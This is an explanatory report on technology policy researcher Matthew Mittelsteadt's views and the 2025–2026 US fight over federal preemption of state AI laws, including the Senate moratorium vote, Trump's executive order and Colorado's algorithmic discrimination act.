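# Matthew Mittelsteadt on state AI laws and federal preemption

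## Who is Matthew Mittelsteadt, and what did Congress propose to do about state AI laws?

Matthew Mittelsteadt is a technology policy researcher who writes about artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and trade. He worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, and then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. During those years, states began to pass their own AI laws, including Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions, and Republicans in Congress began trying to stop them. The dispute is about whether the states or Congress should write the rules for AI, and what happens in the meantime if Congress writes none.

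### Career and newsletter

Mittelsteadt holds a bachelor's degree in economics and Russian studies from St. Olaf College, a master's in public administration from Syracuse University and a master's in cybersecurity from New York University, according to the Cato Institute's staff biography, *Matt Mittelsteadt*. He worked in the private sector in healthcare IT. He was a research fellow at the Institute of Security, Policy, and Law before joining the Mercatus Center, whose *Matt Mittelsteadt* lists him as technologist for its AI and Progress program. He studied the design of AI regulation, critical infrastructure and the supply of AI talent.

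Mittelsteadt probably moved from Mercatus to Cato in the winter of 2024–25, though neither employer publishes the dates he worked there. Mercatus lists a December 2024 newsletter issue among his work. By March 2025 he was writing on Cato letterhead, in Mittelsteadt (2025), *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*, a submission to the White House science office. Cato, his most recent known employer, calls him a technology policy research fellow. *Matt Mittelsteadt*, a speaker page from ITIF, another Washington think tank, gives the same title and lists a May 2025 panel.

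He started his newsletter, Digital Spirits, around the start of 2023. In the launch post he complained that most frameworks for AI policy were "heavy-handed" and that classical liberalism, which favors individual liberty, free markets and limited government, had only "partially sketched-out ideas" to offer instead. He wanted to work out a classically liberal AI policy, publish new ideas for others to criticize, and trace what the government had done about AI since the 1950s. The name plays on "animal spirits", John Maynard Keynes's phrase for the irrational impulses in an economy. According to SideStack's directory entry, *Digital Spirits*, he first published the newsletter in association with the Mercatus program.

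Very little of this work is about state law. The March 2025 comments mention the states in one passing sentence. No title in the Digital Spirits archive from July 2024 to March 2025 names a state AI law, and neither does any title on his Mercatus page, where most are about federal bills, federal agencies and trade. Reletter's *Digital Spirits*, a directory page that counts 46 issues of the newsletter, shows only one between late March and December 2025, on the cost of cybercrime, so he was hardly using it while Congress fought over the moratorium. The December issue, Digital Spirits' *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, is about AI-run cyberattacks, though it came out in the same month as President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. He has also given radio and podcast interviews, including one on the Cato Daily Podcast about whether Congress can regulate AI. Readers mostly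 have to infer his view of a particular state statute from his writing about regulation in general.

### What preemption is

Federal preemption means that a valid federal law can override state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Where a statute is silent, a court may still set a state law aside because nobody could obey both laws at once, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or because the court concludes that Congress meant federal law alone to govern the field. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, classed the 2025 proposal as express preemption because the proposal's text named the kind of state law it barred.

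Preemption usually comes with a federal rule that replaces the state rules. Federal regulators certify aircraft, for example, and a state cannot add its own design standard. The 2025 moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed at AI, but it included no such federal rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) blamed this for "a key conceptual confusion" in the debate, because the provision would have stopped the enforcement of most state AI laws "without supplying a federal replacement". Someone can therefore want Congress to take over AI regulation from the states and still oppose ten years in which neither regulates. Others can favor the moratorium precisely because it would have left AI to the market and to older laws.

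### Section 43201(c)

The House put the moratorium into H.R. 1, the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) barred states, counties and cities, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that supported the moratorium, quotes the operative text in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*.

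The clause was broad in two ways. It would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, including those already on the books. Legislatures could still have passed AI bills, but state attorneys general could not have brought cases under them until the ten years ended in July 2035. The definitions were also broad. An "automated decision system" was any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A tenant-screening score would have qualified even if it involved no chatbot or neural network.

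The bill would still have let states keep laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits, zoning and procurement for it. States could also have charged reasonable, cost-based fees, provided they treated AI like comparable technology, and enforced provisions that carried a criminal penalty. The most important exception in practice covered generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not anyone uses AI, such as a civil rights statute that forbids discrimination in hiring. The bill would have blocked a statute that requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, as well as Colorado's 2024 act, which imposed duties specifically on AI developers and deployers. Courts would have had to decide case by case how to treat statutes that mixed general and AI-specific provisions. A general privacy act, for example, could have lost its section on automated profiling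 and kept the rest.

### The Senate and the 99–1 vote

The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, according to *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The Senate then took it up under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws could have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states grants to build internet networks where service is poor.

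Unlike preemption, a funding condition lets a state keep and enforce its law if it turns the money down, so the pressure depends on how much the state stands to lose. Cruz presented the condition as attached to $500 million in new broadband money, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put the whole program, some $42 billion, at risk. A large state could have refused at modest cost under Cruz's reading, but a poor rural state would have had almost no choice under Cantwell's.

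As opposition grew, supporters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", added exceptions and cut its length from ten years to five, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization. Cruz had negotiated the five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

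Hung (2026), in the law journal article *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the attempt to impose a decade-long moratorium. The vote did clearly reject that text, but the 99 to 1 tally is a poor guide to how senators felt about preemption in general, because Cruz voted for removal too. The tally combines senators who objected to any federal override with others who still wanted one but could see that this version had lost. What happened over the next five months better fits a rejection of that text alone.

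### The defense bill and the executive order

By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes preemption. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a provision that would struggle to pass alone can be attached to it. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one, and tied the request to competition with China, Reason (2025) reported. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, which *Patchwork or Consensus*, an April 2026 memo from the Institute for Family Studies, counts as preemption's second failure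 in Congress.

The White House had also drafted an executive order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy," which leaked in November. It would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and had the Commerce Department withhold federal money, which Reason likened to the failed Senate moratorium. Trump signed a revised order on December 11, 2025, that kept both measures.

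The signed order directs the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force, which can sue states, arguing that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. It directs the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considers onerous and, as far as federal law allows, to make states with such laws ineligible for certain leftover BEAD funds. It also calls on the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether their existing powers could override some state requirements, and calls for a national framework to be proposed to Congress.

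None of this overrides a state law by itself. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so each part of the plan needs someone else to act: a judge must accept the task force's argument, a state must give up a law to keep its grant, or Congress must pass the framework. Whether a federal agency could override state AI laws is less clear. A federal regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it, and no statute gives any agency general authority over AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

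Lawsuits can still have an effect before any judge rules. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, News From The States reported. Colorado then replaced the act with a narrower one on May 14, 2026, according to an update to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado Enacts First Risk-Based AI Regulation Law* (2024).

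### The 2026 House draft and the new Congress

The next serious proposal was bipartisan. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft framework that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is shorter and narrower than the 2025 moratorium. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would bar state laws on AI development. By that description, it would cover a state rule about how a company trains or tests a model, but apparently not one about how a landlord or hospital uses a finished system. A law that puts duties on both developers and deployers would likely cause disputes over where development ends and deployment begins.

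Unlike the moratorium, the draft also includes federal measures. Kelley (2026) explained in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would write existing federal AI programs into statute. It would also extend through fiscal 2035 the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies share information about cyber threats with the government. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and by late summer supporters of the states could cite a Senate vote from only a year earlier.

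As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws as a class. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January after winning November's midterm elections, which changes who will write the next proposal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an article with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, expects the patchwork of state laws, with their differing definitions and duties on the same subject, to outlast the election, but thinks a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post by Mittelsteadt's colleague at Cato, notes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law before 2029 would therefore probably need to include some limits on state laws to win the president's support and some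 federal duties to win the support of the Democratic majorities.

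## What does he say about the Colorado AI Act and other algorithmic discrimination bills?

Mittelsteadt did not discuss the Colorado act, or the similar bills in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut, in the two 2024 policy briefs that set out his principles. He came closer in July 2025, when he was at the Cato Institute and criticized a White House plan to use AI grants as leverage over state AI laws. In a Cato statement, he called the plan a mistaken attempt to revive "the failed AI moratorium" and predicted that the grants would be too small to change what states do. He was objecting to the method, so the statement doesn't show what he thought of the state laws themselves. Below the statement, Cato lists a commentary called *The Safety Risks of the Coming AI Regulatory Patchwork*, which is apparently also his, so he has probably written about state laws as a group.

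The 2024 briefs are more useful for judging Colorado's act, because in them he explains which kinds of rules he thinks work badly.

### Old law before new law

The Mercatus Center lists two public comments in which he urged a sectoral approach, one on AI accountability and one on competition in AI and cloud services. Under this approach, the agency that already oversees a field such as medicine or lending also oversees AI in that field, and no single law covers AI everywhere.

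In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, Mittelsteadt (2024) proposed that the federal government build on existing law. Each agency would first review its statutes and announce which of them apply to AI. His model was the Federal Communications Commission, which clarified the law for callers without a new statute by ruling that an older law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. A federal office would then combine the agencies' findings into a map of who regulates what, which would also show Congress the gaps and contradictions. An agency that found an old law a poor fit for AI could ask Congress to change it. For example, the Food and Drug Administration normally approves a medical device once, but software that keeps learning changes after approval, so the agency proposed a process that allows for updates.

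He also wants legislators to regulate conduct rather than models. He argues that laws against fraud and theft have lasted for centuries, while a law written around current technology soon goes out of date. He thinks developers cannot certify before release that a model is free of risk, because laboratory tests miss dangers that people discover only through wide use. That argument is weaker when companies have used a tool for years without checking its results.

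### The machine translation case

His most detailed argument against uniform rules concerns the federal government's own use of AI. In spring 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules under which, by his count, most agencies with AI systems would have to meet 15 new process requirements. In *Lost in (Machine) Translation*, Mittelsteadt (2024) objected that the harm a system does depends on who uses it, where and for what, and that the people closest to its use usually know this best. He wrote that uniform rules treat every system as "guilty until proven innocent" and encourage staff to put procedure ahead of safety and quality.

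Mittelsteadt uses machine translation as an example. The OMB rules applied when software translated a live conversation that directly informed an agency's decision and no competent interpreter was present. Even after the agency approved the software, an interpreter had to keep monitoring it. Mittelsteadt compared this with the current situation, in which many people get no translation at all. About 6.7 million adult citizens have limited English. The office that runs federal workers' compensation regularly deals with speakers of nine languages, but had translated little beyond a few brochures. Even an imperfect translation would have been better than none after Hurricane María struck Puerto Rico in 2017. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, did not have enough Spanish speakers there, and Spanish-speaking residents received disproportionately less help than English speakers on the mainland.

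He still wanted some rules. He supported OMB's requirement that each agency appoint an AI officer and write an AI plan, because it left the details to the agency. He also suggested voluntary guides based on the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with training and secure tools for staff who would probably use AI anyway.

The case shows a harm that rule writers can easily overlook, but not how large it is. FEMA's failure came seven years before the OMB rules, and he gives no example of an agency giving up translation software because of them. His best evidence of the software's quality is a 2020 study in which it preserved the meaning of English–Czech news articles better than human translators did, which is weak evidence of how well it would translate a disability interview.

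The argument is also harder to apply to private employers, because local knowledge helps to manage a risk only if the people who have it also have a reason to use it. A FEMA official who relies on a bad translation does their own job badly. An employer whose software wrongly rejects a good applicant loses little if another good applicant is available, and may never find out.

### How the Colorado act was built

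Colorado's act targeted algorithmic discrimination, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined as a condition in which the use of an AI system leads to unlawful differential treatment or impact. Because the definition included "impact", software could be discriminatory under the act even if nobody intended it to be. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, also quotes this word.

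Most of the duties applied only to high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system was high-risk if a company had developed and marketed it, or substantially modified it, to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected a person's access to things like education, jobs, loans, healthcare, housing or insurance, or the cost or terms of those things.

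Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees buys software that scores job applicants and sends the top twenty to a manager. The manager makes the final choice but sees only those twenty, so the software would very likely count as a substantial factor in the decision. The seller is the developer and the company is the deployer. Each had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination.

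The developer had to give the employer documents on the software's intended uses, training data, known limits and testing, since an employer usually cannot inspect a model it has bought. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, another law firm's guide, the developer also had to notify the attorney general if its testing showed that the software had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to. A credible report from a customer triggered the same duty.

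The employer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The written assessment described the software's purpose, the data it used, the risk of discrimination and the steps the employer was taking to reduce that risk. Before the decision, the employer had to tell applicants that it was using the software. A rejected applicant then received a second notice with the main reasons for the decision, how much the software had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had used. The applicant could correct wrong personal information and appeal.

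These duties dealt with different problems. If the software marked an applicant down for a two-year gap in employment that never happened, the notice gave the applicant a chance to correct the record. But if the gap was real, and the software penalized everyone who had taken time off to raise children, a single applicant could not tell from the notice that women were losing out more often. Seeing that required comparing the results for many applicants, and the assessment made the employer responsible for looking for such patterns.

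A company that met these requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessment if they used the software as intended and did not train it on their own data. They still owed applicants reasonable care and had to give them the notices. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the act "a solid foundation" but wanted stronger enforcement, including a right for individuals to sue.

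### What his principles imply about the act

Applying these principles to the act requires inference. They count most clearly against the risk management program and the impact assessment, which resemble the OMB process requirements he criticized. An employer could complete every form and still use a bad tool. His Mercatus colleague Dean Ball made a similar point about government's own use of AI in *Shaping the AI Revolution* (2024), a companion brief for state and local leaders that Mercatus describes as a product of their collaboration. Ball wanted state agencies to be free to experiment without "time-consuming impact assessments". But Colorado's program was meant to be proportionate to the system and the sensitivity of its data, so it was less uniform than the rules Mittelsteadt criticized.

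The act also covered hiring, lending, housing and insurance in one law instead of taking a sectoral approach. It was not technology-neutral, because a recruiter who ranked applicants with a paper checklist would have had none of these duties, even if the checklist produced the same ranking.

However, the act was closer to his position on conduct than its title suggests. It defined discrimination as treatment or impact that was already unlawful, and its main duties depended on the decision a system helped to make, regardless of the model's size or design. Its new element was a duty to look for discrimination in advance.

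Critics answer that this duty is unnecessary. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that biased hiring software is a discrimination problem, which civil rights law already covers whether a manager or an algorithm makes the choice. Mittelsteadt's preference for clarifying existing law is consistent with this view. But clarification mainly helps companies that want to know their obligations. An applicant who does not know that software made the decision has little reason to suspect it of bias, and one who does know cannot see how it scored anyone else. EFF defends the impact assessment because it requires companies to find and fix problems before an affected person comes forward.

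Part of this reply is compatible with his own framework. He would let an agency ask Congress to amend a statute when AI's particular characteristics make the statute hard to apply, as they could with software that applicants cannot see or examine. He also says policymakers should check that regulators have the technical tools to enforce a law. An attorney general investigating ranking software would need records of how it was built and tested, which the developer's documents could supply. Someone could therefore accept his principles and still support a notice and record-keeping rule within employment law, though probably not Colorado's full program for every field.

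Supporters and critics also disagreed about whether there was enough evidence of harm to justify the act. Its Democratic backers said that algorithms had made biased decisions in hiring, housing, finance and health coverage. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024), a commentary for employers, objected that neither their press release nor the Senate's deliberations identified a single application or claim that unlawful software had denied. This criticism is fair by Mittelsteadt's standard, since he warns governments against giving any one risk too much weight without ample evidence. But if people cannot tell when software has treated them unfairly, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that it rarely happens. Records like those the act required would have helped show how often it does.

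In his March 2025 comments, he argued against federal efforts to control the political slant of AI models, writing that developers cannot completely eliminate bias from AI and that exhaustive testing would be too expensive. Opponents of the Colorado act could borrow that argument, but the act asked for reasonable care, which a company can show without proving that its software is free of bias. Ranking software is also easier to test than a chatbot's politics, because an employer with the relevant data can, for example, compare how often it selects men and women.

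Of the act's requirements, the notices conflict least with his principles. They leave the employer free to choose its tools, and they help people discover problems through use, which is how he expects society to learn about AI's dangers. The act also required any AI system that dealt with consumers to disclose that it was AI unless this was obvious, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *New Colorado AI Act Targeting 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Provides AI Compliance Lessons*. Ball called such disclosure laws reasonable and thought they might even help people adopt AI. The notice after a rejection was more demanding because the employer had to explain how much the software had contributed, which required good information from the developer.

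### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Colorado's act closely followed a Connecticut proposal, Senate Bill 2, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Connecticut's own version failed in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto, and in 2025 it got no further than the state Senate, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, an article from Engine, a group that represents startups.

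Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, saying that its "rigid framework" would most burden small firms and startups without large legal departments. His argument is close to Mittelsteadt's objection to uniform procedures, with the added point that a large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over more sales. An exemption like Colorado's would only partly solve this problem, because a firm with 60 employees may not have a lawyer either.

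These bills were similar by design. The R Street Institute traced Virginia's bill to a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to agree on an algorithmic discrimination bill that any legislature could adopt. About a dozen states had versions pending at the time of the veto.

Texas lawmakers also began with a broad bill like Colorado's, but in 2025 they passed a much narrower law. It forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes alone does not prove intent. The law is closer to Mittelsteadt's preference for policing conduct. It would also do little about the employment-gap example, in which nobody meant to disadvantage women. Texas also created a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies can test AI under relaxed rules. *US State AI Legislation*, a review by IAPP, an association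 of privacy professionals, counts it as the second in the country after Utah's.

FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that about 9 percent of the bills it tracked became law, and most of those that passed concerned government use of AI or state investment. Other legislatures also turned away from broad laws like Colorado's and toward disclosure rules for particular uses. These rules are easier to reconcile with Mittelsteadt's principles, though nothing indicates that he influenced the change.

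### Delay and replacement in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about Colorado's act when he signed it in May 2024. He warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and that differing state laws could deter innovation and competition. Adam Thierer, a critic of the act, cited those remarks in his testimony for the 2025 hearing *AI at a Crossroads* as support for federal preemption. He also noted that Polis had endorsed a moratorium like the one Congress considered that summer.

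Legislators introduced an amendment in the last days of the regular 2025 session but didn't vote on it before the session ended, according to IAPP. They later postponed the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to EA Crux Project's *Colorado AI Act (SB 205)*. Thierer attributed the delay to the act's costs and confusing provisions, while Engine noted that it would give legislators time to consider further changes in 2026. The lawsuits followed, and the narrower replacement came on May 14.

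The replacement came less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect, so no employer had to comply with the original. Colorado therefore has no record of what the assessments would have cost or whether they would have uncovered discrimination that civil rights law had missed. The retreat shows that people well beyond libertarian think tanks worried about complexity, since a Democratic governor shared that concern from the start. It is weaker evidence that the worries were correct, because legislators were acting on predictions, and by the spring of 2026 they also had a federal lawsuit to consider.

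## Does a patchwork of state laws cost enough to justify federal preemption?

Mittelsteadt has argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would harm consumers, but he has not said in his main statements whether Congress should have passed the proposed ten-year moratorium. He published *The Safety Risks of the Coming AI Regulatory Patchwork* on June 24, 2025, a week before the Senate dropped the moratorium, according to the listing for Cato Podcast's *From Risk to Innovation* (2025). He was due to discuss the proposal with Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, on June 25, according to the Cato Institute's news release *Fireside Chat* (2025).

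In his July statement, quoted by the Cato Institute, Mittelsteadt predicted that the White House's grant plan would bring no "harmonization or deregulation". That wording suggests, but doesn't confirm, that he would have welcomed at least one of the two. He gave no view of the original moratorium in that statement or in his testimony to Massachusetts legislators that September.

### His safety argument

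Mittelsteadt's testimony, *Bills Related to Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (2025), warns of two risks. The first is that transparency rules could leave people more confused. Many state bills would make companies disclose information about their AI, and Mittelsteadt accepts that good information helps people choose products and manage risks. But states could choose from hundreds of possible definitions of AI and require different tests. He imagines a consumer in Fall River, on the Massachusetts border with Rhode Island, who sees a service labeled "AI" on one block and "not AI" a few streets away. People who keep seeing conflicting safety data may misread or start to ignore it.

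He adds that tests of AI go out of date almost as soon as experts introduce them, so Massachusetts would almost certainly measure something different from other states. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, but it applies to Congress too. A federal law that fixed one test would make results consistent across states, but the test would soon be out of date nationwide.

He considers the second risk more serious. Heavy or conflicting rules could deny people AI that would make them safer, such as cybersecurity tools and driverless cars. In 2024 a cyberattack on the payment processor Change Healthcare delayed chemotherapy and other care, and cost 12 Massachusetts hospitals about $24 million a day. AI tools can find security weaknesses and rewrite old code in safer programming languages. He argues that attacks could spread from a state that restricted these tools, because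 computer systems connect across state lines. On driverless cars, he cites 44,762 deaths on American roads in 2023 and data from Waymo, which reports 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. He writes that people "simply won't use the technology" if they can't legally ride across state lines.

These numbers show how much people could lose if states blocked useful AI, but they provide little evidence of how likely states are to block it. Mittelsteadt names no bill that would forbid a security tool, and Waymo built its safety record while each state was setting its own rules for driverless cars. His point about borders is stronger for long-distance trucks than for robotaxis, because most robotaxi trips stay within one metropolitan area.

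Economists call this kind of loss an opportunity cost, and one of his colleagues analyzed state and local AI rules in those terms in a June 2025 Cato Institute paper. Opportunity costs are real but hard to check, because nobody can count the products that companies decided not to launch. Most advocates of preemption therefore talk about compliance.

### How differing laws add to costs

A late-2025 Cato Institute post, apparently by Mittelsteadt's colleague Jennifer Huddleston, makes the usual case that a patchwork is costly. A company that sells nationwide may have to do separate compliance work for each state, which is hardest on small firms. Huddleston adds that even laws friendly to industry can create this burden. If every state ran its own regulatory sandbox and none recognized the others' approvals, a startup would have to apply fifty times.

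Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose ten states regulate the same product, and learning and meeting each state's rules costs $50,000 regardless of company size. The total of $500,000 is 25 percent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million a year, but 0.05 percent for one that takes in $1 billion. That cost might drive the small firm out of the market but would barely affect the large one.

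If the other nine states largely copied the first, each would add only $5,000 of work, and the total would fall to $95,000, or 4.75 percent of the small firm's revenue. The firm would face the same number of laws, but complying with them would cost less than a fifth as much.

In this example, complying with one national rule as strict as the first state's would still cost $50,000. The differences between state laws therefore add $450,000 in the first case and $45,000 in the second, and a uniform rule of the same strictness could save at most those amounts. Any further saving would require weaker rules, which would also protect people less.

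A small firm might sell in only two or three states, or fall under an exemption. But software is easy to sell everywhere, and *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that small companies can't wall off individual states as larger ones might. That point is plausible, though a16z invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in the answer.

A patchwork can also be costly when one large state sets the terms for everyone. A company that can't afford to build a separate version for California, or to leave that market, may apply California's rules to all its customers. Huddleston calls this the "Sacramento Effect" in an article for Reason. Nicastro, in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who gives the example of California's privacy agency, whose rules on automated decisions he says force companies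 that operate nationally to reengineer their products.

This second cost partly replaces the first. A company that builds one product to satisfy California doesn't also pay to design separate versions for the other 49 states, although it still has to check that the product is legal there. Opponents of state laws sometimes add the two costs as if every company would pay both in full.

The objection to a dominant state is also partly about democracy, because people in Texas or Ohio can't vote out California's legislators. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein and Mittelsteadt's former Mercatus colleague Dean Ball worry that one state's view of acceptable AI risk "may not be representative of the country as a whole" (quoted in Lawfare, 2025). Vice President JD Vance said, in more partisan terms, that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

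### How many laws there are

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 AI bills and fifty states going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies answered with a count from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. MultiState found 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them, or 12 percent, and only 26 of those regulated AI directly.

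The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab counts a similar number of bills, which it collects from state legislative records, mostly through LegiScan, a bill-tracking service. Its database held 1,065 state bills active in 2025 by August 11, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025), which opposed the patchwork argument and stressed how few of the bills had passed. Ball, who supports federal preemption, also thinks the total is misleading. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, he describes the vast majority of the 2025 measures as harmless and says many of them create committees to study AI.

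Few of the bills concerned how companies build advanced models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified 2.9 percent of the bills it tracked under frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Another 5.4 percent were about AI safety. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6 percent, and automated decisions and high-risk AI for 11.7 percent. These are shares of bills, not of laws, and some bills in other categories could also affect developers. A bill on generative AI might, for example, require a company to change its model so that people can recognize its output.

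By October 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted laws on the most powerful AI models. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because of this overlap, a company that has prepared for one law should spend less preparing for the next, unless the definitions or deadlines conflict. Small firms rarely build such models, so the example of the $2 million company does not apply well to these laws.

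Costs depend more on how much states copy from one another than on how many bills they introduce. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University computationally compared 1,804 state and federal bills and found that legislators often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU, 2026). This borrowing makes the $95,000 case more realistic than the $500,000 one, but it doesn't guarantee low costs. Two almost identical bills can still define AI differently, which may decide whether a product is covered. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer point to such differences in definitions in Lawfare.

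The low number of enacted laws also doesn't show that the burden is small. One strict law in California could cost companies more than a hundred laws that create study committees. Estimating the burden would require measuring what firms spend on compliance.

The main arguments don't include those measurements. Neither Mittelsteadt's testimony nor Huddleston's Cato post gives a compliance figure. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the moratorium, cites a projection that differing state privacy laws would cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year. That figure can't simply be applied to AI laws, because privacy laws cover almost any company with customer data, while many AI laws cover only particular uses or a few developers.

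### Can companies and states live with differences?

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and public policy, think the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow". In Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), they argue that both parties have good reasons to support state AI laws, since everyone has an interest in being protected from harm by large technology companies. They point to Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove the moratorium.

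Privacy law offers them some support. Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026) reports that after California passed its consumer privacy act, many companies designed their products around it instead of making separate ones for the other 49 states. It also reports that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, and that large companies lobby in state capitals too. So the largest firms can comply with the rules and help write them. This reply is weaker for small firms, which can do neither, and it doesn't address the objection to California setting national policy.

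The second reply is that states can test different policies and learn from the results. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, accepts that inconsistent rules are a problem but opposes a moratorium because it would stop these experiments. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that many legislatures working at once will think of ideas that a single regulator would miss.

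Chilson answers that an experiment has to stay contained. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," Chilson told Nicastro. This argument is persuasive for rules on training a model, because a company trains a model once and then sells it everywhere. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated frontier systems developed in the state, where many leading models come from. Frazier and Thierer argue that the bill would have let California dictate AI development across the country.

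The case for preemption is less persuasive for rules on how AI is used. If Illinois requires employers to tell applicants about hiring software, an employer in Georgia does not have to change anything, and researchers can compare the two states. States also need time to enforce a law before anyone can learn from it. Colorado never had that time with its 2024 act, and no state would have had it under a ten-year ban on enforcement.

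### Would older laws fill the gap?

The moratorium's critics also objected that no federal rules would replace the state ones. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their residents.

Supporters reply that many laws would have remained. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, points out that states could still have passed new technology-neutral rules, and that consumer protection, civil rights and common-law remedies would have survived. Huddleston similarly argues that in most of the cases people worry about, the problem is a bad actor who happens to use AI, and that fraud and discrimination laws already cover that person.

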